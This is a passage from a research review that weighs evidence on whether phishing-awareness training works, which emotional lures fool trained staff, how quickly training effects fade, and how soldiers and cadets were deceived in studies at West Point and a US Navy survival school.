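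The clustering of failures among the same employees is fairly mild. If the same people had failed every time, only about 13% of staff would have clicked on any of the eight emails. Hundreds of employees avoided the first seven emails and then clicked on the eighth, so passing several tests does not guarantee safety. An employer who watched only a short list of habitual clickers would miss most of the people an attacker could eventually catch.

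In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) examined the same pattern in the records of 19,341 university employees, who received up to 17 simulated attacks between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't. Most of this gap seems to come from lasting differences between people, such as how demanding their jobs are or how well they understand computers. The researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing a training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

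An effective training page should have made people less likely to click again. Hydari and colleagues suspect that a friendly page with no penalty teaches people that clicking is harmless. Their data can't establish this because everyone who clicked saw a page, leaving no untrained clickers for comparison. It is also possible that the page helped a little and that the people who clicked differed from the rest in ways the statistical adjustment missed.

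By the same method, the rise was about 4 points when the next email used none of the same persuasive cues, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and about 11 points when it used exactly the same ones. People were therefore most likely to repeat the kind of mistake they had just been taught about. The rise almost disappeared after pages that explained both how emotion or mental shortcuts mislead people and how to report a suspicious email. This is an encouraging hint for training in composure, but the university did not assign the pages at random, and it used the emotional explanation only after emails that also appealed to curiosity.

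If some people are lastingly more prone to clicking, employers might do better to give them more training. A US healthcare institution tried this in a programme that Gordon and colleagues evaluated in 2019. Staff who failed five or more simulated attacks over two years had to take a more intensive course, yet they still failed more often than their colleagues over the next five simulations. According to Bender and colleagues' summary of the study, both groups clicked less as the tests went on, but the course did not seem to speed up the decline. Because everyone who had failed that often had to take the course, there was no equally susceptible group without it. However, people chosen for a bad record tend to improve somewhat by chance, which should have made the course look better than it was.

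### Teaching or reminding

One large trial found that training made employees more likely to click on phishing emails. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT, which sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees, chosen at random, were shown a training page if they fell for an email, for example by entering a password. The training group clicked 3,593 times, and the other group clicked 3,087 times. Repeated clicks are a fairer comparison, because nobody saw the training page before failing once. In the training group, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other group.

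The researchers suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. Of those who answered a later questionnaire and remembered the page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought that the company had just stopped a real attack. But only 151 people completed the questionnaire, and feeling safe does not necessarily make people careless. Such pages are also unlikely to do harm generally, because in the San Diego trial even the groups with static pages clicked less than the control group on most lures.

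The same company also tested warnings that a message looked suspicious, which it placed above the simulated emails in some employees' inboxes. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, while two other groups of about the same size, who saw short or detailed warnings, clicked 1,427 and 1,289 times. Warning employees before they decided whether to click therefore cut clicks by about two-thirds, whereas the page of advice shown after a click did not help. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of warnings, because the company put them only on its simulated emails, and an employee who noticed this could have used a warning to identify a test.

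If people can avoid a suspicious email when prompted, perhaps they lack attention more than knowledge. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tested this idea on 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland, who received three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Some who entered their login details on the fake website saw a training page. Others received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A control group received neither.

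Among people who had failed at least once, 7.9% of the control group (about ten people) fell for all three emails, compared with 0.7% (one person) of those who saw the training page and 1.5% (two people) of those who received the warning. With so few people, these differences are less impressive than they look. The share who fell for two of the three was 24% in the control group, 21% with the training page and 14% with the warning. The warning email, which taught people nothing about phishing, therefore did at least as well as the training page.

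The researchers conclude that training works mainly as a reminder that phishing exists. Their interviews support this, since even people who had failed repeatedly said the page told them nothing new or useful. However, the warning was also copied to the employee's manager, which may itself have made employees more careful. Requiring people who failed twice to complete the training brought no significant improvement.

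Punishing employees who fall for simulated phishing emails can have a larger effect than teaching them. In a 2020 field experiment by Kim, Lee and Kim, which Bender and colleagues describe, a manufacturing company punished a random group of the employees who fell for a simulated email. They were visited by a member of the security team, temporarily lost access to the company's internal network, had to explain themselves in writing, and learned that their annual appraisal might suffer. Their failure rate on the next email was 25 percentage points lower than that of unpunished employees, but they still failed about twice as often as people who had not fallen for the first email. Such punishment might also make employees reluctant to admit real mistakes, and that harm could outweigh the benefit to the employer.

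### The case for training

Bender and colleagues found a better result for training than the San Diego trial did. They sent two simulated phishing emails, two weeks apart, to about 11,000 employees of a large health company in Florida, and randomly assigned who would get feedback on how they had handled the first. Among employees who fell for the first email, 50% of those who got no feedback fell for the second, compared with 40% of those who immediately saw a page telling them of the mistake and how to avoid another.

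About 960 people fell for the first email, so a gap of ten points is unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback also helped people who had ignored the first email. A week later, some of them received a message congratulating them on not falling for it and asking them to report such emails. Of those who received the message, 20% fell for the second email, compared with 22% of those who did not, and 10% reported it, compared with 7%. The rise in reporting is some evidence that feedback improved recognition. The main weakness is that the researchers tested people only once more, after two weeks, so the improvement may not have lasted.

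The San Diego result may also understate the lesson's effect on people who received it. The 1.7-point gap is an average over everyone in the trained groups, including the many who had not yet clicked and so had not yet seen a training page. The share of employees who had failed at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. If it rose steadily, about 30% had already failed when a typical later email arrived, and the 1.7-point gap would correspond to nearly six points among those who had seen a page. This rough estimate is closer to the Florida trial's result.

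The control groups also received regular training. Everyone at UC San Diego Health had to take the annual course, and the Swiss company trained its staff when they joined and gave them refreshers every year. These trials therefore measure the effect of adding one more web page, and an employer cannot use them to predict what would happen if it stopped training altogether.

The most common defence of phishing training is that the trials tested poor training that hardly anyone read. People do learn when they spend time on it. Bender and colleagues cite a small 2007 study in which volunteers were better at identifying fraudulent websites immediately after playing a training game for 15 minutes. But volunteers in a laboratory know they are supposed to look for fraud. A nurse who opens an email between patients is thinking about something else, and may fail to use knowledge she could easily apply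 in a quiz.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory training in a trial of 12,511 employees at a US financial technology company. One group watched videos and took a quiz, a second also practised on examples of phishing emails, and a control group had no training until the study was over. The analysis included only people who had completed their part. Each person then received one simulated phishing email within three months. Among trained employees, 10.5% clicked and 9.7% reported the email, compared with 9.8% and 8.9% of the control group. Neither difference was statistically significant.

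The title overstates the evidence. The control group had only 462 members, because the company needed most employees to complete the annual training on time. With so few, the true effect on clicks could plausibly be anywhere from a reduction of about two percentage points to an increase of about three and a half. So the trial can rule out a large average benefit, such as halving the failure rate, but not one as small as the benefit in San Diego.

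Training may have helped people with the hardest emails, an exception to the trial's overall result that would matter for high-stakes operators. Rozema and Davis graded their emails with the NIST Phish Scale, which rates an email as harder to detect when it contains fewer visible errors and fits the recipient's work more closely. People clicked on 7.0% of easy emails and 15.0% of hard ones, so the scale worked as intended. Training seemed to increase clicks on easy emails and perhaps reduce them on hard ones, and chance alone would produce a pattern this strong only about 1.4% of the time. If training does help with the hardest emails, the overall average does not show its most valuable effect. But there is no obvious reason why a course would make people worse at spotting clumsy emails, and only about 170 people in the control group can have received a hard one. Rozema and Davis did not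 treat the pattern as a finding, and testing it would require a trial with a larger control group.

The defence is therefore partly right. Feedback after a mistake can make another failure less likely, at least for a couple of weeks, and most employees ignore the usual lesson. But making people complete the training has not produced a clear improvement. Ho and colleagues accept that a very different method, such as live teaching tailored to each person's misunderstanding, might do much better, but no trial described here has tested one. Even in the Florida experiment, which had the best result for teaching alone, 40% of the people who received feedback after failing once failed again.

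### Doctors, nurses and office staff

These trials provide much less evidence about role training, because they rarely separate participants by profession. The records Ho and colleagues analysed did not identify people's jobs, so the largest trial at a hospital cannot show whether doctors and nurses did better than accountants.

*Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covers more than 2.9 million simulated emails at six hospitals, with a median click rate of 16.7%. Employees were less likely to click after repeated campaigns, a result often cited in favour of training, but there was no control group, so the improvement could have come from easier lures. The median rate doesn't show whether hospital staff are easier to fool than staff at the financial technology company, where the rate was 10.4%, because the two groups received different emails.

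A small experiment at a large Norwegian hospital comes closest to testing clinicians alone. In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues randomly sent staff one of two versions of a security questionnaire. One version included a message meant to make readers uncomfortable about any gap between their beliefs about phishing and their behaviour. Both groups then received a simulated phishing email that exploited a geopolitical crisis in the news, which was likely to arouse strong feelings. Of 819 people, 432 (53%) clicked.

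Among people who had answered the questionnaire, 14 of the 32 who saw the message clicked (44%), compared with 22 of the 34 who did not see it (65%). With such small groups, the data are compatible with anything from a 45-percentage-point reduction in clicking to a three-point increase. The combined click rate may be more informative. Overall, 36 people clicked (55%), about the same as the rest of the staff, even though nearly nine in ten of the 66 were doctors or nurses and more than a third had over 20 years' experience. Sixty-six people and one email can't settle whether clinical training protects against phishing, but these results show no sign that it did.

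The type of work seems to make some difference. In the earlier trial by Lain and colleagues, shop and branch workers who used a single specialised program all day fell for more simulated phishing emails than either office staff or employees who rarely used a computer at work. Office staff reported 22% of the simulated emails they received, compared with 7.6% for the branch workers. Familiarity with ordinary email may explain this better than professional skill does, but the company did not randomly assign people to jobs, so other differences between the groups could matter. A hospital that already runs such tests could compare occupations for less money than a laboratory could, by sending doctors, nurses and clerks the same lures and recording each recipient's job.

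## Which lures work on trained staff, and how fast training fades

Researchers have studied which feelings lures exploit most successfully in trained staff, and how long the effects of training last, but mostly without the control groups that made the randomised trials informative. Even a trial that compared doctors with clerks would probably average its results over several lures and several months, which would hide the answers to both questions.

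### A year of emotional lures at 20 companies

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, analysed more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails that a European holding company sent to just over 1,300 employees of its 20 subsidiaries in 2024. The researchers wrote 31 templates and labelled each by whether it appealed to fear, curiosity, greed or altruism. They also noted whether it contained personal details, sounded urgent or authoritative, or seemed to come from inside the company. Employees clicked on a link, downloaded an attachment or entered information in response to 5.1% of the emails.

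Appeals to helpfulness correlated most strongly with failure (ρ = 0.070), followed by apparent internal origin (0.060) and personal details (0.046). Curiosity (0.024) and fear (0.020) correlated more weakly. Greed had no significant correlation with failure, and urgency and authority had almost none.

Spearman's ρ runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. Squaring 0.070 gives 0.0049, so the appeal to helpfulness accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in who failed. That sounds negligible, but correlations with rare events tend to be small even when the cue matters. When the cue and the failure are both yes-or-no, the gap between the failure rates with and without the cue is:

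ρ × √(p(1 − p)) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

Here p is the overall failure rate, 5.1%, and q is the share of emails that used the cue. About 22% of the emails appealed to helpfulness, judging by how many groups of employees received each template. The gap is 0.070 × 0.220 ÷ 0.414, or about 3.7 percentage points, so roughly 8% of the helpfulness lures succeeded, compared with 4% of the others. A security manager should care about a lure that doubles the failure rate, even though the cue hardly helps predict whether a particular employee will fail.

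It is less clear that the wish to help caused the doubling. The correlation is highly statistically significant, but the calculation treats every email as separate evidence, and only six templates appealed to helpfulness. Two of them, a request from the personnel department to update personal information and a follow-up about a "quick approval", produced about three-quarters of the failures in this category. The other four had an average failure rate of about 4.2%, the same as templates with no appeal to helpfulness. An employee who updates a personnel record is probably following a routine more than trying to help.

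The simplest plea in the set, "Can you assist me with this?", contained personal details and seemed to come from inside the company, so it combined the three strongest cues. It fooled 0.8% of recipients. The "quick approval" email combined the same three cues and fooled 10.6%. Tóth and colleagues confirmed their results with a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between months, but not between templates. The differences between templates seem to matter more than the emotional labels.

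The ranking of individual templates is also unreliable near the top and bottom, because some templates went to only one or two groups. The company had divided employees at random into 30 groups of roughly 40 people. The most successful template imitated a notification from Jira, a program for tracking tasks, and fooled 36% of its recipients. It went to two groups, so about 27 people fell for it, which is enough to show that it was a good lure but not that it would fool a third of the whole workforce. A document-signing request came second with 12.5%, or about five people in one group. The personnel request came third with 10.8%, and this figure is much more reliable because the request went to 23 groups. A DHL delivery notice fooled nobody, but it went to only one group. Even a lure that fools 7% of staff on average would fool nobody in a group of 40 about one time in twenty.

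The authority result needs similar care because the researchers counted about three-quarters of the templates as authoritative, including the DHL notice and an invitation to a Zoom webinar. None of these templates is much like a doctor giving a nurse an order.

### Did the training halve the failure rate?

The share of emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January, before the compulsory lessons started, to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter of the year. Employees who failed had to complete a short lesson before resuming work, so they could not close the page, as most of the clickers in San Diego did. Tóth and colleagues attribute the fall to regular tests and immediate, compulsory feedback together.

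The training may have helped, but the company had no untrained control group, and the lures changed from month to month. Even among templates that reached at least ten groups, failure rates ranged from 0.6% to 10.8%, and the rates for the San Diego lures varied even more. A different mix of emails could therefore halve the failure rate by itself. In their controlled trial, Rozema and Davis found no clear benefit from compulsory training.

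The failure rate was lowest in August, at 2.8%, when the offices were almost empty for a week and many people ignored their email or read it late. In the periods when new employees joined, they made up less than 10% of the workforce but about a quarter of the failures, so they failed about three times as often as their colleagues. Every new employee had to pass an online security course to gain access to the company's systems, but this evidently didn't bring them up to their colleagues' level. Their colleagues may have benefited from the monthly tests, or may just have known what a normal message from the personnel department looked like.

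The researchers also report that about 70% of those who failed once did not fail again, and they credit the feedback. Their distribution gives a figure closer to 65%, since 35.5% of employees failed at least once and 23% failed exactly once. Even without any learning, if every employee received ten emails and had a 5.1% chance of failing each one, about 41% would fail at least once, and 78% of those would fail only once. Repeated failures were more common than this, probably because some people are more prone to failing than others. The feedback might still have helped such people, but the 70% figure is not evidence that it did.

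### Do other workplaces show the same pattern?

The largest comparable set of records comes from a consulting firm that sent 429,418 simulated phishing emails to staff at 77 client companies between November 2018 and April 2020. Quinkert, Degeling and Holz (2021), in *Spotlight on Phishing*, calculated the click rate for each kind of appeal.

| Appeal | Correlation with failure, 20 subsidiaries | Click rate, 77 client companies |
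|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.070 | 15.2% |
| Curiosity | 0.024 | 13.8% |
| Fear, or pressure to act | 0.020 for fear, about 0 for urgency | 14.3% |
| Authority | about 0 | 14.1% |
| Financial gain | not significant | 7.3% |

Appeals to helpfulness rank first in both columns, and offers of money do poorly. Quinkert and colleagues suggest that such offers are unusual in office email and that people already associate them with fraud. The two sets of records differ on authority and pressure, which did nearly as well as helpfulness at the 77 companies. But about four-fifths of the emails there that asked for help or invoked authority also put pressure on the recipient, so these averages cannot separate the effects of the three appeals.

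Emails that combined pressure, curiosity, trust and authority had a click rate of 34%. They were disguised as internal company information, such as an updated emergency plan. Emails that combined only curiosity and a request for help had a click rate of 6%. Quinkert and colleagues explain that the least successful combinations mostly came from supposed outsiders, such as customers. An apparently internal message was also among the better lures at the 20 subsidiaries. The most consistent result of the two studies is therefore about where a message seems to come from, more than what it makes people feel.

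*Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace* (2018) comes closer to high-stakes work. Williams, Hinds and Joinson examined more than 60,000 simulated phishing emails at one large organisation in the UK's critical national infrastructure. According to REF 2021, a national assessment of British university research, they found that urgency and authority led to "substantially higher click-rates". This contradicts the result from the 20 subsidiaries. But the organisation used only nine different emails, so a few unusually convincing ones could have produced this result as well.

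Tóth and colleagues suggest that people have become used to urgent and authoritative messages and now distrust them. Alternatively, urgency may persuade some people and alert others. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of personalised phishing emails written by language models, participants commented on what made the messages convincing or unconvincing. Of the clearly positive or negative comments on urgency, 52.4% were positive. Some participants found an email more realistic because it had a deadline, while one asked, "why the pressure?" If these reactions cancel out, urgency has an average effect close to zero, even though it makes some people easier to deceive.

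Laboratory results don't settle the disagreement. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), participants agreed to interact with 26.6% of the messages that used fear, 23.3% of those that used curiosity and 13.3% of those that used authority. The most common reason for agreeing to a frightening message was fear, for example about the participant's account and finances. Many who rejected a message from an authority objected that the sender was using an inappropriate channel. This objection is sensible, but it depends on knowing how bosses or officials normally communicate, which people can learn at work without phishing training. However, these participants were only stating a choice in a laboratory.

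The recipient's circumstances may matter more than the email's emotional wording. In *User Context* (2018), Greene, Steves and colleagues drew on four and a half years of workplace phishing exercises to propose that the recipient's context explains who falls for a phishing email. For example, a false invoice is more convincing to a clerk who is expecting an invoice. In a 2023 field study of 133 employees in a university's finance division, Wright, Johnson and Kitchens found that people in workgroups under more time pressure were more likely to fall for simulated phishing, according to a summary by Hydari and colleagues. Employees who are already behind with their work may hurry even when an email isn't urgent.

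None of these studies tested composure by comparing emotional and neutral versions of the same request. Tóth and colleagues report that all the cues lost effectiveness at a similar rate over the year. If training caused that decline, better recognition or general caution is a likelier explanation than composure. A single email also arouses much milder feelings than a long correspondence with an apparent lover, which employers can hardly simulate with their staff.

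### How fast knowledge fades

In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) measured how long employees of a German state office for surveying and land records could still tell phishing from genuine email after a course. The employees attended a compulsory three-to-four-hour tutorial on phishing, passwords and general security. Volunteers then looked at screenshots of ten phishing emails and ten genuine ones and judged which were which. The researchers tested different people at each date, so nobody could improve through practice, and analysed answers from 409 people in all.

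They measured performance with d′ ("d-prime"), which is separate from the d used earlier to compare two groups. Let H be the share of phishing emails that a person calls phishing, and F the share of genuine emails that the same person wrongly calls phishing. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who guesses, or who calls everything phishing, gets a d′ of about zero. The last column below converts each average into the share of answers that a person with no leaning towards either answer would get right.

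| Time of test | People tested | Average d′ | Equivalent share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | 71% |
| Straight afterwards | 35 | 2.13 | 86% |
| After 4 months | 34 | 1.60 | 79% |
| After 6 months | 37 | 1.46 | 77% |
| After 8 months | 54 | 1.39 | 76% |
| After 12 months | 36 | 1.55 | 78% |

The improvement was still statistically significant after four months but not after six, so Reinheimer and colleagues recommend a reminder after half a year. On average, about half of the gain had gone by the fourth month, and scores changed little after that. The small drop between four and six months could easily be due to chance in groups of this size, so the loss of significance is weak evidence that the knowledge disappears after four months. People tested after a year, who had received no reminder, did almost as well as those tested after four months.

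A non-significant result also does not rule out a real benefit. At six months, the data are compatible both with no remaining improvement and with about three-quarters of the original improvement. The safest conclusion is that people lose much of what they learn within a few months and may keep some of it for a year. An employer that waits six months to give the first reminder has probably missed the steepest part of the decline.

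A later Karlsruhe study seems more encouraging. In *Phishing awareness and education*, Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues gave students an online version of the course, with exercises they had to pass before moving to the next chapter. The students identified 63% of the phishing emails before the course, 90% straight afterwards and 85% five months later. However, the researchers could analyse only 16 of the 46 students who started, and those 16 may have been the most conscientious. The students also saw the same screenshots each time, so some of the improvement may have come from remembering the test.

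The students forgot some lessons much faster than others, which matters because an attacker can choose whichever trick people have forgotten. After five months, they still caught every link to an address unrelated to the supposed sender. But when an address differed only slightly from the real one, such as "arnazon" for "amazon", they caught 46% before the course, 71% straight afterwards and only 42% five months later. This could be because noticing a misspelling takes close attention every time, whereas a simple rule about mismatched addresses is easier to remember.

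### Whether behaviour fades too

In both Karlsruhe studies, participants knew they were looking for phishing and could already see the address behind each link, so the scores measure knowledge rather than behaviour at work. Behaviour could fade sooner than knowledge, but it could also last longer, because someone who has forgotten the details may still habitually ignore unexpected links.

The annual course that Ho and colleagues studied in San Diego had no detectable short-term effect on behaviour. At the 77 client companies, the click rate fell from 19.1% in the opening weeks of each campaign to 10.6% in the longer phase that followed, and Quinkert and colleagues found no later rise that would suggest fading awareness. But their study had no control group, and 16 of the companies did not improve. The consultants also kept sending test emails throughout, so each one reminded people of the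 last. To find out how long any improvement lasts without reminders, an employer would have to stop the tests for a random group of staff and test them again months later.

Luo's *Phish me once, shame on you; phish me twice, shame on me* describes an eight-month field study in which more than 8,000 employees followed one of three training schedules. Employees on an "expanding" schedule, presumably one with increasingly long gaps between lessons, best retained what they had learned. This would fit the Karlsruhe results, in which people forgot most in the first few months. But Luo gives no figures in the summary and doesn't say whether retention means correct answers or fewer clicks, so an employer can't tell how much a better schedule would help.

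Who gets the feedback may matter as well. The University of South Florida's *Falling for “fake” phishing* describes three experiments in which thousands of students received simulated phishing emails over several weeks and months. Some saw a lesson as soon as they clicked. In other cases, everyone received a message explaining the test a few days later, whether or not they had clicked. The researchers found that telling everyone worked better and helped people stay alert for months. *Timing of Feedback After Phishing Simulations*, an earlier account of the project by Yin, Mullarkey and colleagues, describes a randomised design that also tests the two kinds of feedback together.

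The advantage could come from reaching more people, from the delay, or from both. The researchers argue that people who have just made a mistake may feel exposed and become defensive. But in a Swiss trial by Lain and colleagues, delayed training worked about as well as immediate training, which suggests that the advantage more likely comes from reaching more people. The university's announcement does not give the size of the benefit. The participants were students, and KnowBe4, a company that sells phishing training, provided software and research funding.

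### Learning to recognise lures, or remembering to be wary

A refresher could reduce failures by renewing people's ability to tell false messages from genuine ones, or by making them suspicious of everything for a while. The second effect would explain why the deterrent emails in the Swiss trial worked at least as well as lessons. But a nurse who is suspicious of everything may ignore a genuine urgent message and harm a patient.

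The Karlsruhe researchers' method can separate the two effects. Besides d′, they calculated a "criterion", C, which measures a person's leaning towards one answer:

C = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A person with a negative C is quick to call emails phishing, and a person with a positive C is inclined to trust them. Before the course, the students studied by Berens and colleagues had a C of 0.27, and they accepted 80% of the genuine emails but caught only 63% of the phishing. These results contradict Berens and colleagues' reading of a positive value as a sign of excessive caution.

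The tutorial at the German state office raised employees' d′ substantially without significantly changing C, so they had learned to recognise phishing, at least on screenshots, and had not simply become more suspicious. This is the best evidence that a proper course can teach recognition, but the improvement fell by half within four months.

The reminders helped less than the original tutorial. Six months after the tutorial, Reinheimer and colleagues gave each of four further groups a text, a video, a set of interactive examples or a much shorter text, and tested them straight afterwards. Average d′ scores ranged from 1.56 for the short text to about 1.8 for the best reminder. All but the short-text group scored significantly higher than the scores from before the tutorial. But people who had received no reminder scored 1.46 at the same date, so a reminder added at most about a third of a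 point, compared with a full point for the original tutorial.

After the interactive examples, C also fell to −0.43, a significant shift towards suspicion. Together with the d′ score, this implies that people would flag about 90% of phishing emails and 33% of genuine ones, compared with about 77% and 24% for people without a reminder. Much of the apparent gain in catching phishing therefore came from people being more willing to call any email phishing.

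The reminders' lasting benefit is uncertain because the evidence for it depends heavily on the few people whose answers could be matched. Another six months later, the researchers could match the answers of only 12 to 17 people in each of three reminder groups, and these people scored between 1.77 and about 1.95. In the unmatched results, the reminder groups scored between 1.54 and 1.73, while people who had never received a reminder scored 1.55.

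In university records analysed by Hydari and colleagues, people who had clicked on a simulated email and seen the training page were about 1.8 percentage points more likely to report the next one if it used none of the same persuasive cues, with almost no increase if it used exactly the same cues. If the page had taught people to recognise the trick that had just fooled them, the benefit should have been greatest when that trick returned. The result fits a little better with the page acting as a general reminder to be careful, though the comparison was not randomised.

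Quinkert and colleagues acknowledge that their records contain only phishing emails, so the 77 companies could not tell whether their staff had become better at judging email or were just clicking on less of it. Field trials could distinguish the two by including genuine messages that look unusual, such as a real request from a new supplier, and counting how many of them employees report or ignore. A refresher that teaches recognition should reduce failures without increasing these false alarms, while one that only makes people wary should increase them.

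## Studies of soldiers deceived in training and on exercise

If role training protects anyone from deception, it ought to protect soldiers, because armies expect their enemies to lie and teach recruits to function while tired and afraid. Researchers have deceived cadets at West Point, sailors and marines at a US Navy survival school, Dutch soldiers home from Afghanistan, and troops on an exercise in a NATO country. These studies show how trained people fail, and at West Point the weakness seems to have come from the training itself. None of the studies included comparable civilians, so they can't show whether military training made people harder to fool.

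### An invented colonel at West Point

In spring 2004 the United States Military Academy at West Point sent a false email to 512 cadets, about 12% of its students. Aaron Ferguson, who designed the test, describes it in EDUCAUSE's *Fostering E-Mail Security Awareness*. He chose four cadets at random from each year group in each of the academy's 32 companies. The email, supposedly from a Colonel Robert Melville, told cadets that there was a problem with their grade report and asked them to click on a link to check it. Cadets could have detected the deception by checking the academy's address book, which listed no such colonel, or by noticing that his office was supposedly on the seventh floor of a building that they visited fairly often and that has no seventh floor.

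Ferguson had predicted that at least 75% would click, and 80% did. Among first-year cadets, 90% clicked, although all of them had taken four hours of lessons on information security, including one that covered viruses and other malicious software.

The lure combined worry with authority. It arrived three weeks before the end of the semester, when cadets were thinking about their grades, and one said afterwards that any email containing the word "grade" got immediate attention. Another had doubts about the message but decided it had to be genuine because a colonel had sent it. According to EDUCAUSE, cadets treated any email from a colonel as something to act on, whatever it asked and whatever the reason. At the 20 European subsidiaries, an appearance of authority made almost no difference to who failed. Office workers can put off a manager's email, but the academy was training cadets to carry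 out a colonel's instructions promptly, and had taught them this far more thoroughly than email security.

The click rates by year count against this explanation. If obedience comes from training, cadets with more years of training should have clicked more, but about 80% of the older cadets clicked, compared with 90% of the first-years. The sample included 128 first-years, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. First-years may feel least able to question a colonel, or older cadets may have learned what colonels' emails normally look like. Every cadet also received the same message, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the colonel and how much from the grades. Ferguson could have separated the two by having a fellow cadet sign half of the emails.

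Three days before the lure, the academy's commandant happened to send seniors a genuine email asking them to come in, check their grade reports and sign them. This may have made the lure more convincing, but it probably made little difference, because seniors clicked about as often as second- and third-year cadets, who had not received that email.

The academy repeated the test on nearly all its students. Dodge and Ferguson's *Using Phishing for User Email Security Awareness* compares a run in September 2004, before that year's security training, with one in November 2005, within two weeks of the training. The emails asked cadets to click on a link, open an attachment or enter their social security number. A fourth kind asked them to download a program, but technical faults spoiled the results. The researchers concluded that the recent training had made little difference, though they wanted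 more data before being sure. The comparison was not controlled, since the two runs took place at different times of year and most of the cadets in the second had already been through the first. That experience should have made the training look better than it was.

Cadets failed less often in these runs than in the original test. Dodge and Ferguson attribute this to the original's small sample, but sample size can't explain the difference, because a figure of 80% from a random sample of 512 has a margin of error of only about 3.5 percentage points. Timing is a better explanation. Cadets have few grades to worry about in September, so the same story about a grade report should provoke less emotion then than just before final exams. If so, the lower failure rate is some evidence that emotion mattered, but the later emails also included new kinds of request, and word of the first test had presumably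 spread.

Most of the cadets who failed the later tests said they had found the emails odd but had responded anyway, so they had at least half recognised the deception. Similarly, in the experiment by Kircanski and colleagues, excited and angry participants were more willing to buy a product even though they did not find its advertisement more believable. More lessons in spotting odd emails would add little for a cadet who has already spotted one. These cadets lacked a routine for acting on doubt, such as looking up an unfamiliar colonel in the address book, which takes a few seconds and doesn't require disobeying anyone.

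Cadets who took part in both of the later runs got better at avoiding links and attachments but kept giving away personal information. Dodge and Ferguson worried more about the disclosures, because the cadets would soon be army officers with secrets to keep.

### False memories at Survival School

Resistance training deals with deception more directly than anything cadets learn. In *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events*, Morgan, Southwick and colleagues (2013) tested 861 US Navy and Marine Corps personnel at the end of a Survival School course to see whether misinformation could change their memories of an event that had frightened them a day or two earlier.

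The course began with four days of classes and four days of evading capture in the wild. Trainees then spent 72 hours in a mock prison camp. About 12 hours after arriving, each faced an interrogator alone for roughly 30 minutes in a lit room. They had to keep eye contact, and a dissatisfied interrogator could slap them, punch them in the abdomen or slam them into a wall. In earlier research at the school, trainees' stress hormones had risen further than those of pilots landing on an aircraft carrier at night for the first time. After the interrogation, trainees were kept in isolation with little food or sleep, and heard a propaganda speech by the camp's "commandant". They completed the memory test in a classroom after their release, about 36 hours after the interrogation.

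A control group of 158 answered neutral questions, such as whether the interrogator had carried a weapon. Another 372 answered leading questions that assumed false details. One question asked what their interrogator had argued about with an armed colleague who interrupted the session, although there was no such colleague, and a later one asked them to describe the interrogator's own weapon.

| False detail that the trainee reported | Neutral questions | Leading questions |
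|---|---|---|
| Interrogator's glasses | 4 of 158 (2.5%) | 74 of 372 (20%) |
| Telephone in the room | 16 of 158 (10%) | 365 of 372 (98%) |
| Interrogator's uniform | 35 of 158 (22%) | 316 of 372 (85%) |
| Interrogator's weapon | 5 of 158 (3%) | 100 of 372 (27%) |

The highest figures are the least trustworthy. The leading question about the uniform offered two colour schemes, both false, and an exhausted trainee might have picked one just to finish the form. The researchers had told everyone to admit when they didn't remember, but asking for a description of the telephone strongly implied that there was one. The weapon result is more convincing, because soldiers have good reason to notice whether the man hitting them is armed.

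A third group of 85 people received their misinformation inside the camp. About an hour after the interrogation, a researcher entered each trainee's cell and handed them a photograph of a man who had not interrogated anybody there. While the trainee held it, the researcher asked whether "your interrogator" had given them food or a blanket, or let them talk with other prisoners. The researcher never said that the man in the photograph was the interrogator. Later, the trainees looked at nine photographs that included this man but not the real interrogator.

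In the misled group, 91% wrongly identified someone, and 84% of those people chose the man from the cell. In the control group, 53% wrongly identified someone, even though they had spent half an hour looking at their interrogator and nobody had misled them about his face. Of those people, 15% chose the man from the cell, close to the one in nine expected from random picking. Overall, 76% of the misled group and 8% of the control group chose him.

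The last group watched one of three videos that appeared to show the propaganda speech. The researchers had edited weapons into two of them. Of the trainees who saw a doctored video with staff they knew, 51% later reported that there had been weapons at the speech, compared with 11% of those who saw a doctored video with strangers and 5% of those who saw the undoctored video. The difference between 5% and 11% could easily be due to chance.

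Morgan and colleagues suggest that people accept misinformation more readily when it comes with familiar faces or people they see as authorities. That would fit the West Point result, but a simpler possibility is that the familiar faces made the video look like a real recording of the event. A trainee who remembers one speaker but sees another has good reason to think the video shows a different occasion. Doctored recordings are dangerous because it is often reasonable to trust an apparently genuine recording over one's own hazy memory.

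Three of the paper's chi-square values appear to have misplaced decimal points. Chi-square measures how far a set of counts departs from what one would expect if the misinformation had no effect. For the weapon question, the paper reports a chi-square of 3.9 and a p-value below 0.001, but in a comparison like this one, a p-value that low requires a chi-square of at least 10.8. Recalculating from the counts gives about 39 for the weapon, about 27 for the glasses (the paper has 2.6) and about 195 for the uniform (the paper has 1.9). The effect is large whether or not these are misprints.

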